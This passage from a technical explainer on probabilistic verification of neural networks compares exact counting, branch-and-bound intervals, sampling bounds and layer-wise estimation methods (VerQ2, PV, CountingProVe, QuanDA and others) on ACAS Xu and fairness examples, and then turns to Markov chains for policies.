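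One example compares two networks that detect Parkinson's disease from 22 measurements of a patient's voice. For one patient, letting two of the measurements take any value gives $33^2 = 1{,}089$ inputs, of which network A misclassifies 12 and network B misclassifies 273. Over 11 such regions, though, B classifies 95.4% of the inputs correctly on average, compared with 90.4% for A, and 74.9% in its worst region, compared with 42.7% for A. Which network is safer therefore depends on the region, even with exact counts.

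Their tool, VerQ2, explores the network as a tree of cases. Each ReLU has three: the sum is at most 0, so the unit outputs 0; the sum is too large for the device to store, so the device replaces it with the largest number it can store; or the sum is in between. VerQ2 follows each case that Z3, a general-purpose constraint solver, can't rule out. At the end of each branch, it has a list of inequalities describing the inputs in that case, and it counts how many of those inputs the network misclassifies.

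The inequalities include rounding. With four bits after the binary point, the device stores 0.75 as the integer 12 and 0.6875 as 11. Their product is 132, in units of 1/256, and the device rounds $132/16 = 8.25$ to 8, which stands for 0.5. VerQ2 expresses the rounding of a result $e$ to an integer $n$ as

$$16n - 8 \le e < 16n + 8,$$

and 132 does lie between 120 and 136. The count is therefore exact for the network as the device runs it, including its rounding errors.

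VerQ2 counts the misclassified inputs in a branch by finding them one at a time, as FANNet does with counterexamples, until none are left. The method is fast when violations are rare. In one region with 2,951,578,112 inputs ($7^8 \times 8^3$), VerQ2 found that exactly 374 are misclassified. If it runs out of time, the inputs it has found still give a sound lower bound on the violation rate.

Downing and colleagues ran 160 tests on networks with up to 70 hidden units, allowing 11 measurements to vary by up to 0.2 and setting a limit of 30 minutes:

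| Result | Tests | VerQ2, average time | Trying every input, estimated time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact, no violations | 114 | 56 s | 22 hours |
| Exact, some violations | 5 | 74 s | 25 hours |
| Lower bound on violations only | 41 | 18 minutes | 25 hours |

In 114 of the 119 cases with an exact result, the count was 0, which a qualitative verifier could also have established. VerQ2 counted all the violations in only five of the 46 cases that had any. The estimates in the last column also assume a slow program that processes roughly 40,000 inputs per second. A graphics processor could probably run such small networks on many millions of inputs per second.

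### An interval that must contain the probability

With continuous inputs, a program can't check every input, but it can often prove that an entire cell is safe or that an entire cell is unsafe. Suppose that cells which overlap at most at their edges cover the input region. Let $\mathcal{C}_{\text{unsafe}}$ be the cells that the program has proved unsafe and $\mathcal{C}_{\text{safe}}$ those it has proved safe. Every input in an unsafe cell violates the property, so the violation probability $p$ is at least the total probability of these cells. No input in a safe cell violates it, so $p$ is at most 1 minus the total probability of the safe cells:

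$$\sum_{C \in \mathcal{C}_{\text{unsafe}}} \Pr[C] \;\le\; p \;\le\; 1 - \sum_{C \in \mathcal{C}_{\text{safe}}} \Pr[C].$$

The width of the interval is the total probability of the undecided cells. To narrow it, the program splits those cells and tries again.

Let $x$ be uniform between 0 and 1 and unsafe when $x > 0.72$, so the true probability is 0.28. With ten equal cells, the seven below 0.7 are safe and the two above 0.8 are unsafe. This gives the interval $[0.2, 0.3]$. Halving the undecided cell shows that everything above 0.75 is unsafe, which raises the lower bound to 0.25. Further halvings continue in the same way:

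| Undecided cell | Interval for $p$ |
|---|---|
| 0.7 to 0.8 | [0.2, 0.3] |
| 0.7 to 0.75 | [0.25, 0.3] |
| 0.7 to 0.725 | [0.275, 0.3] |
| 0.7125 to 0.725 | [0.275, 0.2875] |

A coarse partition gives a wide interval, but the interval still contains the true probability. If $x$ is unsafe only between 0.701 and 0.709, a chain built from the midpoints of ten cells gives a violation probability of 0. The cells themselves give the interval $[0, 0.1]$, which contains the true value of 0.008.

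### Proving that a cell is safe

To prove something about a whole cell, a program needs bounds on the network's output there. The simplest method is interval arithmetic, which passes a lower and an upper limit for each value from layer to layer. Take the earlier network

$$y = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - 3) + \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2),$$

with $y \ge 3$ unsafe, and let its inputs now take all values between 0 and 3. In the cell with $1 \le x_1 \le 2$ and $0 \le x_2 \le 3$, both sums lie between −2 and 2, so each ReLU outputs at most 2. Interval arithmetic concludes that $y \le 4$, which leaves the cell undecided. In fact the cell is safe. The estimate is too high because the first ReLU reaches 2 only when $x_2 = 3$ and the second only when $x_2 = 0$.

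Cutting the cell at $x_2 = 1.5$ solves the problem, since in each half one of the ReLUs then outputs at most 0.5 and $y$ can't exceed 2.5. Cutting a cell further can therefore help even when no boundary runs through it.

Linear bounds often make the cut unnecessary. For a sum $z$ between −2 and 2, the graph of the ReLU lies on or below the straight line from $(-2, 0)$ to $(2, 2)$, so $\mathrm{ReLU}(z) \le (z+2)/2$. Applying this to both ReLUs gives

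$$y \le \frac{(x_1 + x_2 - 3) + 2}{2} + \frac{(x_1 - x_2) + 2}{2} = x_1 + 0.5 \le 2.5.$$

The input $x_2$ cancels out, which interval arithmetic can't take into account. CROWN, a widely used method, carries linear bounds of this kind through every layer of a network.

A grid can also be misleading. This network's violation probability was 0.25 on the sixteen grid points but is 0 on the continuous square, because all the unsafe inputs lie on the edge $x_1 = 3$.

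### Branch and bound

Boetius and colleagues turned these ideas into a program called PV, for "Probabilistic Verification". It starts with one cell, the entire input region, and with 0 and 1 as its bounds on the probability. It then repeats the following steps:

1. Select a batch of undecided cells, usually those with the highest probability. Deciding one of these would narrow the interval the most.
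2. Compute bounds on the output in all the selected cells at once, with CROWN or a similar method, on a graphics processor.
3. Remove the cells that these bounds prove safe or unsafe, and adjust the upper or lower limit of the interval by their probability.
4. Split each of the remaining cells in the batch along one input.

A slightly better version of the first step also takes into account how tight the output bounds are and favours cells that seem close to being decided.

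The cells are boxes because the probability of a box is easy to calculate when the inputs are independent. It is the product of one probability per input. PV also handles some kinds of dependence between inputs, using Bayesian networks or mixtures of distributions with independent inputs. It can't calculate the probability of a box exactly when the inputs follow a correlated normal distribution.

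PV can check requirements that involve several probabilities by computing an interval for each. The fairness test in the hiring example requires a ratio of at least 0.8. Suppose the probability of a "yes" lies in $[0.30, 0.34]$ for disadvantaged applicants and in $[0.36, 0.40]$ for advantaged ones. The ratio is then between $0.30/0.40 = 0.75$ and $0.34/0.36 \approx 0.94$, so the result is still undecided. If further splitting narrows the intervals to $[0.32, 0.33]$ and $[0.37, 0.38]$, the ratio is at least $0.32/0.38 \approx 0.84$, and the network passes.

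Boetius and colleagues prove that PV never gives a wrong verdict. They also prove that under "mildly restrictive conditions", and with suitable rules for choosing and splitting cells, it always reaches a verdict in finite time. For this, the selection rule clearly must not skip any cell forever, and the output bounds must tighten as the cells shrink. If the inputs exactly on the boundary had positive probability, the interval might never close. The true probability also can't equal the threshold exactly. In the example with $x > 0.72$, a program deciding whether $p \le 0.28$ would keep halving cells forever, since both 0.28 and slightly larger values would always remain possible.

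The guarantee also has a practical gap, because PV doesn't correct for the small rounding errors that come from adding many probabilities in floating-point arithmetic. Boetius and colleagues say their approach can be extended to correct for them.

On a robustness test for ACAS Xu networks, PV took 18 seconds on average, compared with 33 minutes for SpaceScanner, an earlier program that divides the inputs into more complicated shapes. PV also took under 10 seconds to solve fairness problems that another program, FairSquare, couldn't solve in 15 minutes.

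### Probabilistic hulls

Li and colleagues use random samples to estimate where the boundary lies, and then cut the cells, which they call "probabilistic hulls", based on that estimate instead of halving them. The inputs follow a normal distribution. If they are correlated, the method rotates the cells to line up with the distribution, so that each cell's probability is still a simple product.

The algorithm starts with a box that contains more than 99.999% of the probability. At each step, it takes the most probable undecided hull and runs the network on sample points from it. If some are safe and others unsafe, the boundary must pass through the hull, so the algorithm draws new samples and mostly keeps those whose outputs are close to the safety threshold. It uses them to build a regression tree, which divides the hull into smaller boxes by cutting along one input at a time. Each cut separates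 high output values from low ones as well as possible, so the cuts tend to follow the boundary. CROWN then checks every new box.

The samples can't make the result wrong because they only determine where the cuts go. If they are unrepresentative, the boxes will be badly chosen and many will remain undecided, but a box still counts as safe or unsafe only if CROWN proves it. The small probability outside the starting box counts as undecided.

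Li and colleagues compared their program with ProbStar, a tool for ReLU networks that tracks how sets of inputs pass through the layers. The following table shows four of the nine ACAS Xu networks they tested, with their results for the safe probability converted into violation probabilities:

| Network | Hulls | Time | ProbStar | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1-6 | [0, 0.0153] | 47 s | [0.0028, 0.0663] | 316 s |
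| 2-2 | [0.0084, 0.0759] | 241 s | [0.0196, 0.1075] | 430 s |
| 3-1 | [0.0279, 0.0767] | 190 s | [0.0305, 0.0861] | 274 s |
| 3-7 | [0.0001, 0.0764] | 386 s | [0.0023, 0.0884] | 465 s |

The hulls gave narrower intervals on all nine networks, but ProbStar had the higher lower bound on eight of them. The comparison of running times somewhat favours the hulls, because ProbStar can't use a graphics processor.

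If both tools' bounds are sound, the true value must lie in both intervals. For network 1-6, this puts the violation probability between 0.28% and 1.53%. The network therefore fails on some inputs, which the hulls alone could not show.

The intervals are several percentage points wide because of the stopping rule. In theory, the algorithm can continue until the total probability of the undecided hulls is as small as the user wants. In these experiments, it stopped examining any hull with a probability below 0.00001. The interval for network 3-7 is 0.0763 wide, so more than 7,600 undecided hulls were left along the boundary.

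A basic branch-and-bound program, which always halves the longest side of a cell, did not finish any of the nine networks within two hours. PV's average of 18 seconds came from a different task, in which PV could stop as soon as its interval was enough to answer the question. The program in this comparison had to reduce every undecided cell to the same tiny size. In a separate test on networks with a smooth function in place of the ReLU, Li and colleagues let both methods run for up to 30 minutes. For network 1-6, the hulls reached a width of 0.018 and simple halving reached 0.060.

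More inputs make the problem much harder. For a nine-input network that controls a rocket landing, the intervals had widths of 0.08, 0.23, 0.27 and 0.65 in four tests. The program stopped processing hulls with a probability below 0.001 in these tests, which accounts for some of the difference. ProbStar did worse in every case, but an interval of width 0.65 still gives very little information about the network.

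### Splitting on neurons

The best qualitative verifiers avoid this problem by splitting on the state of a ReLU rather than on an input. One branch contains all inputs for which the ReLU is active, and the other contains the rest. In a revised version of their paper, *Solving Probabilistic Verification Problems of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (2024), Boetius and colleagues call this approach promising but difficult, because the resulting pieces are no longer boxes and their probabilities take a lot of computation.

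Splitting on the two ReLUs in the network with one ReLU per clause isolates the unsafe region exactly, which boxes cannot do. But the program still has to compute the volume of a piece with slanted faces, which is #P-hard in high dimensions.

Wang and Tsiotras (2025) built a verifier, *BaB-prob*, on this principle. They prove that it always finishes. A ReLU network has finitely many ReLUs, and once a branch fixes the state of all of them, the network is linear there and the lower and upper bounds agree. In practice, they estimate the probabilities of the pieces by random sampling. Their verdicts hold with more than 99.99% confidence in nearly all cases, but unlike the bounds from PV, they are not guaranteed to be correct.

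Wang and Tsiotras compared the two programs on benchmarks from the 2025 verification competition, adding a small amount of normally distributed noise to an input. Each program had two minutes to decide whether the output stays correct with a probability of at least 95%. The table gives the share of cases in which it reached a decision, using the better of two versions of BaB-prob:

| Benchmark | Inputs | PV | BaB-prob |
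|---|---|---|---|
| linearizenn | 4 | 100% | 95% |
| ACAS Xu | 5 | 92% | 48% |
| safenlp (text) | 30 | 42% | 99.8% |
| relusplitter (digits) | 784 | 19% | 100% |
| cifar100 (photographs) | 3,072 | 7% | 57% |

PV is better with four or five inputs, where boxes work well. BaB-prob is much better with 30 or more, probably because small noise changes the state of relatively few ReLUs, however many inputs there are. These percentages measure success at answering a single yes/no question about a probability. Finding a narrow interval for the probability itself would take longer.

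### Comparison with the Markov chain

For continuous inputs, PV and the hull-based method are better than a Markov chain built from grid points because they account for every input in a cell and produce an interval whose width shows how much remains uncertain. The chain gives a single number with no indication of its error.

They also handle larger networks. An ACAS Xu network has as many inputs as the leukaemia network in the Storm experiments and 15 times as many ReLUs, so PV could probably bound the chance of a wrong leukaemia diagnosis for all noise of up to 20%, not just for whole percentages. Decision diagrams give exact counts for networks with hundreds of binary inputs.

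A Markov chain is better suited to properties that involve time. All the methods in this section compute the probability that a single run of the network gives an unsafe output, so they can't express a property such as "no unsafe output within ten steps" or "a warning always comes first". Their results can still be useful for such properties. If the network received a fresh, independent input at every step, an interval of $[0.25, 0.3]$ for a single run would give an interval of about $[0.944, 0.972]$ for at least one failure in ten steps. A controller's inputs aren't independent, so a guarantee for it requires a separate interval for each situation it can be in, and a Markov model that connects them.

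## Estimates from samples and from layer-by-layer propagation

Estimating the violation probability from random inputs lacks the certainty of PV's bounds, but it works for networks far too large to split into cells.

### What a sample guarantees

Draw $n$ inputs independently from the input distribution and run the network on each. Let $Z_i$ be 1 if the $i$-th input violates the property and 0 if it doesn't. The estimate is the share of failures,

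$$\hat p = \frac{Z_1 + \dots + Z_n}{n}.$$

Each $Z_i$ is 1 with probability $p$, so $\hat p$ is correct on average. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages of independent variables between 0 and 1, limits how often it is far off:

$$\Pr\bigl[\,|\hat p - p| \ge t\,\bigr] \le 2e^{-2nt^2}.$$

To keep this probability below a chosen $\delta$, it is enough that $2e^{-2nt^2} \le \delta$. Taking logarithms and solving for $n$ gives

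$$n \ge \frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2t^2}.$$

For an error of $t = 0.01$ and $\delta = 0.001$, this is $\ln(2000)/0.0002$, or 38,005 samples, rounded up. Reducing $\delta$ to one in a million raises the number only to 72,544, but reducing $t$ to 0.001 instead raises it to about 3.8 million.

The size of the network affects only the time per run. An ACAS Xu network has about 13,000 weights, so 38,005 runs take around half a billion multiplications, which a laptop can do in about a second.

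The guarantee applies to the procedure, not to any particular estimate. If a thousand people each estimate a violation probability this way, on average at most one will be off by 0.01 or more, and that person won't be able to tell from the data. The guarantee holds only if the samples are independent and come from the right distribution.

### Rare failures

An error of 0.01 is too large when failures are supposed to occur only one time in a million. Hoeffding's formula with $t = 10^{-6}$ and $\delta = 0.05$ gives a sample size of 1.8 trillion. This is far more than necessary, because the inequality also covers the worst case, where $p$ is close to one half.

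If no sample fails, there is a better argument. A network with violation probability $p$ passes $n$ independent runs with probability $(1-p)^n$. To rule out every $p$ above one in a million with 95% confidence, this must be at most 0.05 for $p = 10^{-6}$:

$$n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1 - 10^{-6})} \approx 3{,}000{,}000.$$

As a rule of thumb, $n$ runs without a failure exclude rates above $3/n$ at 95% confidence. Excluding rates above one in a million therefore takes three million runs, which is easy for an ACAS Xu network but would take days for a network that needs a tenth of a second per input. If any run fails, the $3/n$ bound no longer follows. Estimating a rate of one in a million to within 10% takes roughly 400 million runs at the same confidence.

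### Answering a threshold question early

Often the question is only whether the violation probability is below some threshold $\theta$. If the threshold is 0.1 and the true probability is 0.3, computing the probability to three decimal places would be wasteful.

*Scalable Quantitative Verification For Deep Neural Networks* (Baluta, Chua and colleagues, 2020) introduced PROVERO, an early tool built on this idea. It needs only "black-box" access, meaning that it runs the network without looking at its weights. The user chooses $\theta$, a tolerance $\eta$ and an error probability $\delta$. PROVERO returns "yes" if $p \le \theta$ and "no" if $p > \theta + \eta$, in each case with probability at least $1-\delta$. If $\theta < p \le \theta + \eta$, either result is acceptable.

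PROVERO starts with tests that need few samples because they compare values of $p$ that are far apart. With $\theta = 0.1$, for instance, it might first test whether $p$ is below 0.03 or above 0.06. If the result is below 0.03, the answer is "yes". Otherwise it might test whether $p$ is below 0.15 or above 0.25, and if the result is above 0.25, the answer is "no". If neither test gives an answer, PROVERO halves the gaps and tries again, until it has to distinguish $\theta$ from $\theta + \eta$ directly. Each test gets only a fraction of the permitted error probability, so the chance that any of them gives a wrong result stays below $\delta$.

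For $\theta = 0.1$, $\eta = 0.001$, $\delta = 0.01$ and a true probability of 0.3, Baluta and colleagues report 4,246 samples, compared with over 55 million for plain estimation. An image classifier that takes 70.9 milliseconds per input would need five minutes instead of more than a thousand hours. The larger sample count comes from a loose bound, and Hoeffding's formula gives 10.6 million for the same task, so the reduction is closer to a factor of 2,500 than 13,000. The reduction disappears if $p$ is very close to the threshold.

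The tests covered image classifiers with up to about 50 million hidden units, whereas an ACAS Xu network has 300. For each image, PROVERO searched for the largest amount of noise at which at most about one in a thousand noisy versions is misclassified. This amount often rose and fell with the amount that deliberate attacks needed to fool the network, but the correlation varied from about 0.39 to 0.98 between networks and attacks, so measuring it can't replace a search for adversarial images. Even a rate of one in a thousand leaves an attacker an enormous number of misclassified images.

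### How far outside the safe set?

Counting failures treats an output that barely misses the safe set the same as one far outside it. *SAVER* (Sivaramakrishnan, Pilipovsky and colleagues, 2024) instead records each output's distance from the set's boundary, which is positive outside the set and negative inside. From the same samples, the toolbox can then compute how much larger the set would have to be, or how much smaller it could be, for the network's outputs to stay inside with a given probability.

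Looking at many possible sets after drawing the samples would normally weaken the guarantee. The toolbox avoids this with the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality, which bounds the error for all distances at once and requires the same number of samples as Hoeffding's formula.

In one example, a small network receives inputs from a distribution that produces extreme values very often. Its two outputs should stay within a radius of 20,000 units of the origin with probability 0.999. Estimating this probability to within 0.001 at 99.9% confidence takes 3,800,452 samples. Based on these samples, the radius could shrink to about 767. Scenario optimisation needs only 12,510 samples but returns a radius of about 16,221, because it bases the radius on the most extreme output in the sample.

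The smaller circle contains 99.9% of the *sampled* outputs, but this estimate can be off by up to 0.001, so the true probability could be as low as 0.998. The larger circle contains an output with probability at least 0.999, at the stated confidence. Someone who needs to guarantee 0.999 would need to use the larger circle or recalculate the smaller one with a stricter target.

### Random conditions and random cuts

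Sampling works poorly for rare failures because it finds them only by chance. A solver can search for them, and some methods combine this search with randomness to estimate how many there are.

NPAQ, a 2019 program for binarised networks, belongs to this group. It uses hashing, which adds random conditions until hardly any violations are left, as in the counting method with an NP oracle. Suppose a network with 40 binary inputs has $2^{20}$ violations, or about one in every million inputs. About 20 conditions leave roughly one violation for the solver to find, so the method doesn't need millions of runs. NPAQ is now mainly of historical interest, since BNNQuanalyst gives exact counts and is much faster.

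CountingProVe, which Marzari and colleagues developed because their exact counter was so slow, carries a similar idea over to ordinary ReLU networks. One round works as follows:

1. Try to count the violations in the current box exactly, with a time limit of a fraction of a second.
2. If the time runs out, sample some violating inputs and cut the box at their median along one input, so that about half of them lie on each side.
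3. Toss a fair coin, keep one side, discard the other, and go back to step 1.

When the count succeeds after $s$ cuts, let $r$ be the violation rate in the remaining box and $v$ the box's share of the original region. Each violation had a $2^{-s}$ chance of staying in the box after the coin tosses, so $2^s \cdot v \cdot r$ equals the true violation rate on average, wherever the cuts were made.

The position of the cuts still matters. In the sixteen-input network, the unsafe inputs are the four with $x_1 = 3$. A cut between $x_2 = 1$ and $x_2 = 2$ leaves two of them in each half, so either half has a violation rate of 0.25 and gives the correct estimate, $2 \times \tfrac12 \times 0.25 = 0.25$. If the cut is instead between $x_1 = 1$ and $x_1 = 2$, all four are in the same half, and the estimate is 0 or 0.5, depending on which half the coin selects.

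To obtain a lower bound, CountingProVe multiplies the estimate by $2^{-\beta}$ for a small $\beta$. By Markov's inequality, a non-negative quantity with mean $2^{-\beta}p$ exceeds $p$ with probability at most $2^{-\beta}$. CountingProVe runs $T$ independent rounds and reports the smallest result, which is too high only if every round's result is too high. This happens with probability at most $2^{-\beta T}$, which is $2^{-7}$, or 0.8%, for $\beta = 0.02$ and 350 rounds. The bound remains valid when the cuts are bad, but it becomes weak, since a single round that returns 0 reduces it to 0.

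Applying the same procedure to the safe inputs gives an upper bound on the violation rate. Marzari and colleagues state a confidence of at least 99% for the resulting interval. But each bound has a 0.8% chance of being wrong, so the argument supports only about 98.4% confidence that both are correct.

On networks with two inputs, where the exact rates are known, the intervals contained them. For example, CountingProVe returned an interval of 19.7% to 22.6% when the true rate was 20.78%. CountingProVe took about four hours per network for property $\phi_2$ on five ACAS Xu networks, where the exact counter had timed out after 24 hours. The narrowest interval was 1.67% to 4.10%, for network 2-5, and the widest was 0.45% to 5.01%, for network 2-1.

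Plain sampling would have given a narrower interval than any of the five from CountingProVe. Sampling 38,005 random inputs takes about a second, and Hoeffding's inequality then gives an interval two percentage points wide at 99.9% confidence. Combining counting with a verifier might help when violations are too rare to sample, but the violation rates here are a few percent, too high to test this.

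### Regions that are probably safe

Marzari and colleagues designed the ε-ProVe algorithm to find where the safe inputs are, which a violation rate doesn't show. It divides the region into boxes, much as PV does, but tests each box with random inputs instead of proving bounds on the output. They first give the network a final unit whose output is negative exactly when the property fails. ε-ProVe then counts a box as safe if all its sampled outputs are at least 0, and as unsafe if all are negative. Otherwise it splits the box, down to a minimum side length $\varepsilon$.

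The justification is a result by Wilks from 1942. With probability

$$\alpha = 1 - R^n,$$

at least a fraction $R$ of all further samples will not fall below the lowest of the first $n$. This holds for any continuous distribution, so it doesn't matter how complicated the network is. It is the same calculation as for failure-free runs, with $R = 1-p$.

In one example, two sampled inputs give the outputs 8 and 5, and the whole square they come from is counted as safe. At 95% confidence, though, two samples only guarantee that about 22% of the square is safe, since $0.22^2 \approx 0.05$. Guaranteeing 99.9% of a single box takes 2,995 samples. If a thousand boxes must all meet that guarantee with 95% confidence, each needs a much smaller chance of error, which takes roughly 9,900 samples per box. Even then, a box counted as safe may contain violations. Sampled boxes are therefore suitable for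 finding where a network works well, but not for proving that it never fails there.

### QuanDA: passing probabilities from layer to layer

All these methods run the complete network on each sampled input. QuanDA, which Naseer and her colleagues published in 2023, instead works layer by layer. It estimates the distribution of each unit's value in one layer and uses those distributions to estimate the ones in the next.

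Naseer's starting point is a weakness in earlier work that had measured what share of a network's possible output range is safe. This treats all outputs in the range as equally likely, which they usually aren't. In the network $y = h_1 + h_2$ with sixteen inputs, interval arithmetic gives the range 0 to 6 for $y$. Half of this range is unsafe, although only a quarter of the inputs are. QuanDA is supposed to avoid assumptions about how the values of hidden units are distributed. It has four stages:

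1. *Bounds.* Interval arithmetic gives a lower and an upper limit for every unit.
2. *Strata.* QuanDA divides each unit's range into equal segments, called strata. The experiments use five.
3. *Samples.* For each layer, QuanDA draws values from every combination of strata of the incoming units and computes the resulting outputs. Five inputs with five strata each have $5^5 = 3{,}125$ combinations.
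4. *Weighted scores.* From these samples, QuanDA computes how often an incoming unit's stratum $i$ leads to stratum $s$ of the next unit. It then weights this score by the estimated probability of stratum $i$:

$$\mathrm{WSc}(s) = \sum_i \mathrm{Score}(s, i)\; P(i).$$

The normalised weighted scores serve as probabilities in the next layer. The output layer needs only two strata, one for safe values and one for unsafe values.

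Fifty hidden units with five strata each have $5^{50}$ combinations, about $10^{35}$, so QuanDA splits large layers into groups, samples each group separately and adds up their contributions. Ten groups of five units, for example, would need only 31,250 combinations in the first step. The units in a layer can be calculated independently, so a graphics processor can handle them in parallel. Naseer reports that this was about 3,600 times faster than a single processor thread, although she measured the speed-up only for the first hidden layer. One pass through an ACAS Xu network took 4.5 minutes.

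The results for the first hidden layer confirm her criticism of the earlier work. Even with uniformly distributed inputs, the units' values were far from uniform. Several units in the sample almost always had an output in the lowest stratum, which contains 0, because their sums were nearly always negative and the ReLU replaces negative sums with 0.

### Does QuanDA get the two-input network right?

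Naseer calls the bounds "precise and exact". They are exact for the first hidden layer, because the inputs vary independently. In the two-input network, $h_1$ and $h_2$ can each take any value from 0 to 3, as interval arithmetic predicts. For the output, interval arithmetic adds the two maxima and gets 6, but the true maximum is 3 because $h_1$ and $h_2$ can't both be 3 for the same input. If each of six layers doubled the range like this, the final range would be 64 times too wide. With five strata, all the values that actually occur could then fall into one or two of them.

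The same problem affects the probabilities. Of the sixteen inputs, ten give $h_1 = 0$, three give 1, two give 2 and one gives 3. The distribution of $h_2$ is the same. A method that stores only these separate distributions loses the information about which values occur together. If it multiplies them, as though $h_1$ and $h_2$ were independent, it computes the probability that $y \ge 3$ as $47/256$, or about 0.18, when the true value is 0.25.

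QuanDA's formula doesn't multiply the two distributions, but it doesn't avoid the error either. Suppose each of the values 0, 1, 2 and 3 has its own stratum. When QuanDA computes the scores for $h_1$, it combines every value of $h_1$ with every value of $h_2$ equally often. The table compares the probability of an unsafe output for each value of $h_1$:

| $h_1$ | Probability of $h_1$ | True share unsafe | If $h_2$ is independent | QuanDA's score |
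|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10/16 | 1/10 | 1/16 | 1/4 |
| 1 | 3/16 | 1/3 | 3/16 | 2/4 |
| 2 | 2/16 | 1/2 | 6/16 | 3/4 |
| 3 | 1/16 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Weighted average | | 0.25 | 0.18 | 0.41 |

The scores for $h_2$ are the same by symmetry, so combining the two units doesn't help. (The formula in the thesis adds up the results for the incoming units, but they have to be averaged for the probabilities to sum to 1.) The estimate of 0.41 is worse than the one that assumes independence. The formula weights the values of $h_1$ correctly but treats those of $h_2$ as equally likely, which is the kind of assumption QuanDA was meant to remove.

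The problem doesn't arise in the first hidden layer, because the ACAS Xu inputs in the experiment are independent and uniform. Naseer shows distributions for individual hidden units only from that layer, but the estimates for safety properties have passed through every layer.

Repeating the calculation can't correct this. QuanDA averages many passes and uses Hoeffding's inequality to choose how many, which comes to 547 for an error of 0.05 and a confidence of 87%. The inequality limits the distance between the average and the value that infinitely many passes would give. In the example, that value is 0.41, so more passes bring the result closer to the wrong number. Naseer acknowledges that the bound applies to individual layers and not to the final output.

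At 4.5 minutes each, 547 passes would take about 41 hours. Running the complete network on 547 random inputs takes a fraction of a second and gives the same error and confidence for the violation probability itself. It also preserves all the dependence between units, because each run uses hidden values that occur together.

### Comparing QuanDA with other ACAS Xu results

QuanDA and CountingProVe both analysed property $\phi_2$ with uniformly distributed inputs, so their results should agree. The table shows the probability that the property holds. For CountingProVe, this is 1 minus the violation rate.

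| Network | QuanDA | CountingProVe |
|---|---|---|
| 2-1 | 35% | 94.99% to 99.55% |
| 2-3 | 33% | 95.79% to 98.77% |
| 2-4 | 74% | 96.57% to 99.26% |
| 2-5 | 4% | 95.90% to 98.33% |
| 2-7 | 1% | 94.78% to 97.65% |

The disagreement is far too large to be sampling noise. If QuanDA's column were mislabeled and actually contained violation probabilities, that would roughly explain the results for networks 2-5 and 2-7, but not the other three. The estimate for network 3-3 can be checked independently, because a qualitative verifier had proved that the network satisfies $\phi_2$ for every input in the region. The correct probability is therefore 1 (or 0, if the column is mislabeled), but QuanDA's estimate is 0.42.

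Naseer presents these estimates to demonstrate what the method could be used for. They should not be used to rank the networks by safety. Her running averages settle as the number of passes grows, but one would expect the same of a biased estimate.

### Learning a Markov chain from samples

A further use of samples is to build the Markov chain itself. One chooses a set of states, runs the network many times, records the states that each run passes through, and estimates every transition probability by a frequency:

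$$\hat{\mathbf{P}}(s, s') = \frac{\text{number of moves from } s \text{ to } s'}{\text{number of visits to } s}.$$

A model checker can then analyse the learned chain like any other. Sun and colleagues (2021) applied this approach to group fairness, which compares how often a network gives a favourable answer to different groups of people. The simplest chain for this purpose moves from the initial state to a group, then to "yes" or "no".

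Statistical guarantees for learned Markov chains bound the sampling error in the transition probabilities, and hence in the model checker's answer. They are based on the assumption that the next state depends only on the current one. This assumption can be false if the states are poorly chosen, and collecting more samples doesn't correct the resulting error.

The sixteen-input network again provides an example. Let $y \ge 3$ mean "yes", and let the groups be the people with $x_2 = 0$ and those with $x_2 = 3$. The answer is "yes" exactly when $x_1 = 3$, so both groups have a probability of 0.25 and the network treats them equally. Now suppose someone learns a chain that moves from the group to the value of $h_1$ and from there to the answer. The probabilities of "yes" for each value of $h_1$ are the true shares in the table above. Everyone in the group with $x_2 = 0$ has $h_1 = 0$, so the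 chain gives this group a probability of 0.1. In the group with $x_2 = 3$, all four values of $h_1$ are equally likely, and the chain gives

$$\tfrac14\left(\tfrac1{10} + \tfrac13 + \tfrac12 + 1\right) \approx 0.48.$$

The ratio is about 0.21, so a network that treats both groups alike would fail a fairness test that requires 0.8. The transition probabilities are all correct, but $h_1$ alone doesn't carry enough information, because among people with $h_1 = 0$ the chance of a "yes" still depends on the group. The chain would give the correct ratio if its hidden states contained both $h_1$ and $h_2$, or if it moved directly from the group to the answer.

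The direct chain amounts to plain sampling within each group, so Hoeffding's formula applies to each group separately. Estimating a group's rate to within 0.01 at 99.9% confidence takes 38,005 people from that group. If the group makes up 2% of the population and the samples come from the population as a whole, reaching that number takes about 1.9 million runs.

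## Networks that control a system over many steps

A controller runs repeatedly, unlike the network in the fairness example, which ran once per person. If a network outputs an instruction to descend, its input a second later depends on how the pilot carries out the descent and on what the other aircraft does. The safety question is therefore how likely the system is to fail within $k$ steps.

### Markov decision processes and policies

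A Markov decision process (MDP) describes an environment without specifying how the controller chooses its actions. It has a set $S$ of states, a set $A$ of actions, and a probability $T(s, a, s')$ of moving from $s$ to $s'$ when the controller takes action $a$.

A policy $\pi$ picks an action for each state. A trained network can serve as a policy if it takes the state as input and gives each action a score. With the policy fixed, no open choices remain, and the MDP turns into an ordinary Markov chain with

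$$\mathbf{P}(s, s') = T(s, \pi(s), s').$$

Some networks instead output a probability $\pi(a \mid s)$ for each action, and the controller draws one at random. Such a stochastic policy also gives a Markov chain:

$$\mathbf{P}(s, s') = \sum_{a} \pi(a \mid s)\, T(s, a, s').$$

Both formulas assume that the network's output depends only on the current state. If it also depends on earlier inputs, the state has to include the network's memory of them.

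*Probabilistic Model Checking of Stochastic Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Gross and Spieker, 2024) illustrates the second formula with four positions. From A, the action "up" leads to B with probability 0.2 and to C with probability 0.8, while "down" leads to C with probability 0.4 and to D with probability 0.6. The policy chooses "up" with probability 0.3 and "down" with probability 0.7. The chain therefore moves from A to B with probability $0.3 \times 0.2 = 0.06$, to C with probability $0.3 \times 0.8 + 0.7 \times 0.4 = 0.52$, and to D with probability 0.42.

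Suppose B is a failure. Checking the MDP without the network gives a highest failure probability of 0.2, for a policy that always goes up. Following only the network's most probable action, "down", gives 0. Computing the correct value, 0.06, requires the probability the network gives each action.

For a limit of $k$ steps, the checker sets $p_k(s) = 1$ for every failure state and $p_0(s) = 0$ for all others. The usual weighted average then gives the remaining values:

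$$p_k(s) = \sum_{s'} \mathbf{P}(s,s')\, p_{k-1}(s').$$

### Exact results for small environments

If the environment has few enough states, a program can build the chain one state at a time. Gross and Spieker start from the initial state, run the network there, add every state that its possible actions can lead to, and repeat this for the new states. Storm then checks the finished chain. The number of layers doesn't matter much because the program runs the network without analysing its weights.

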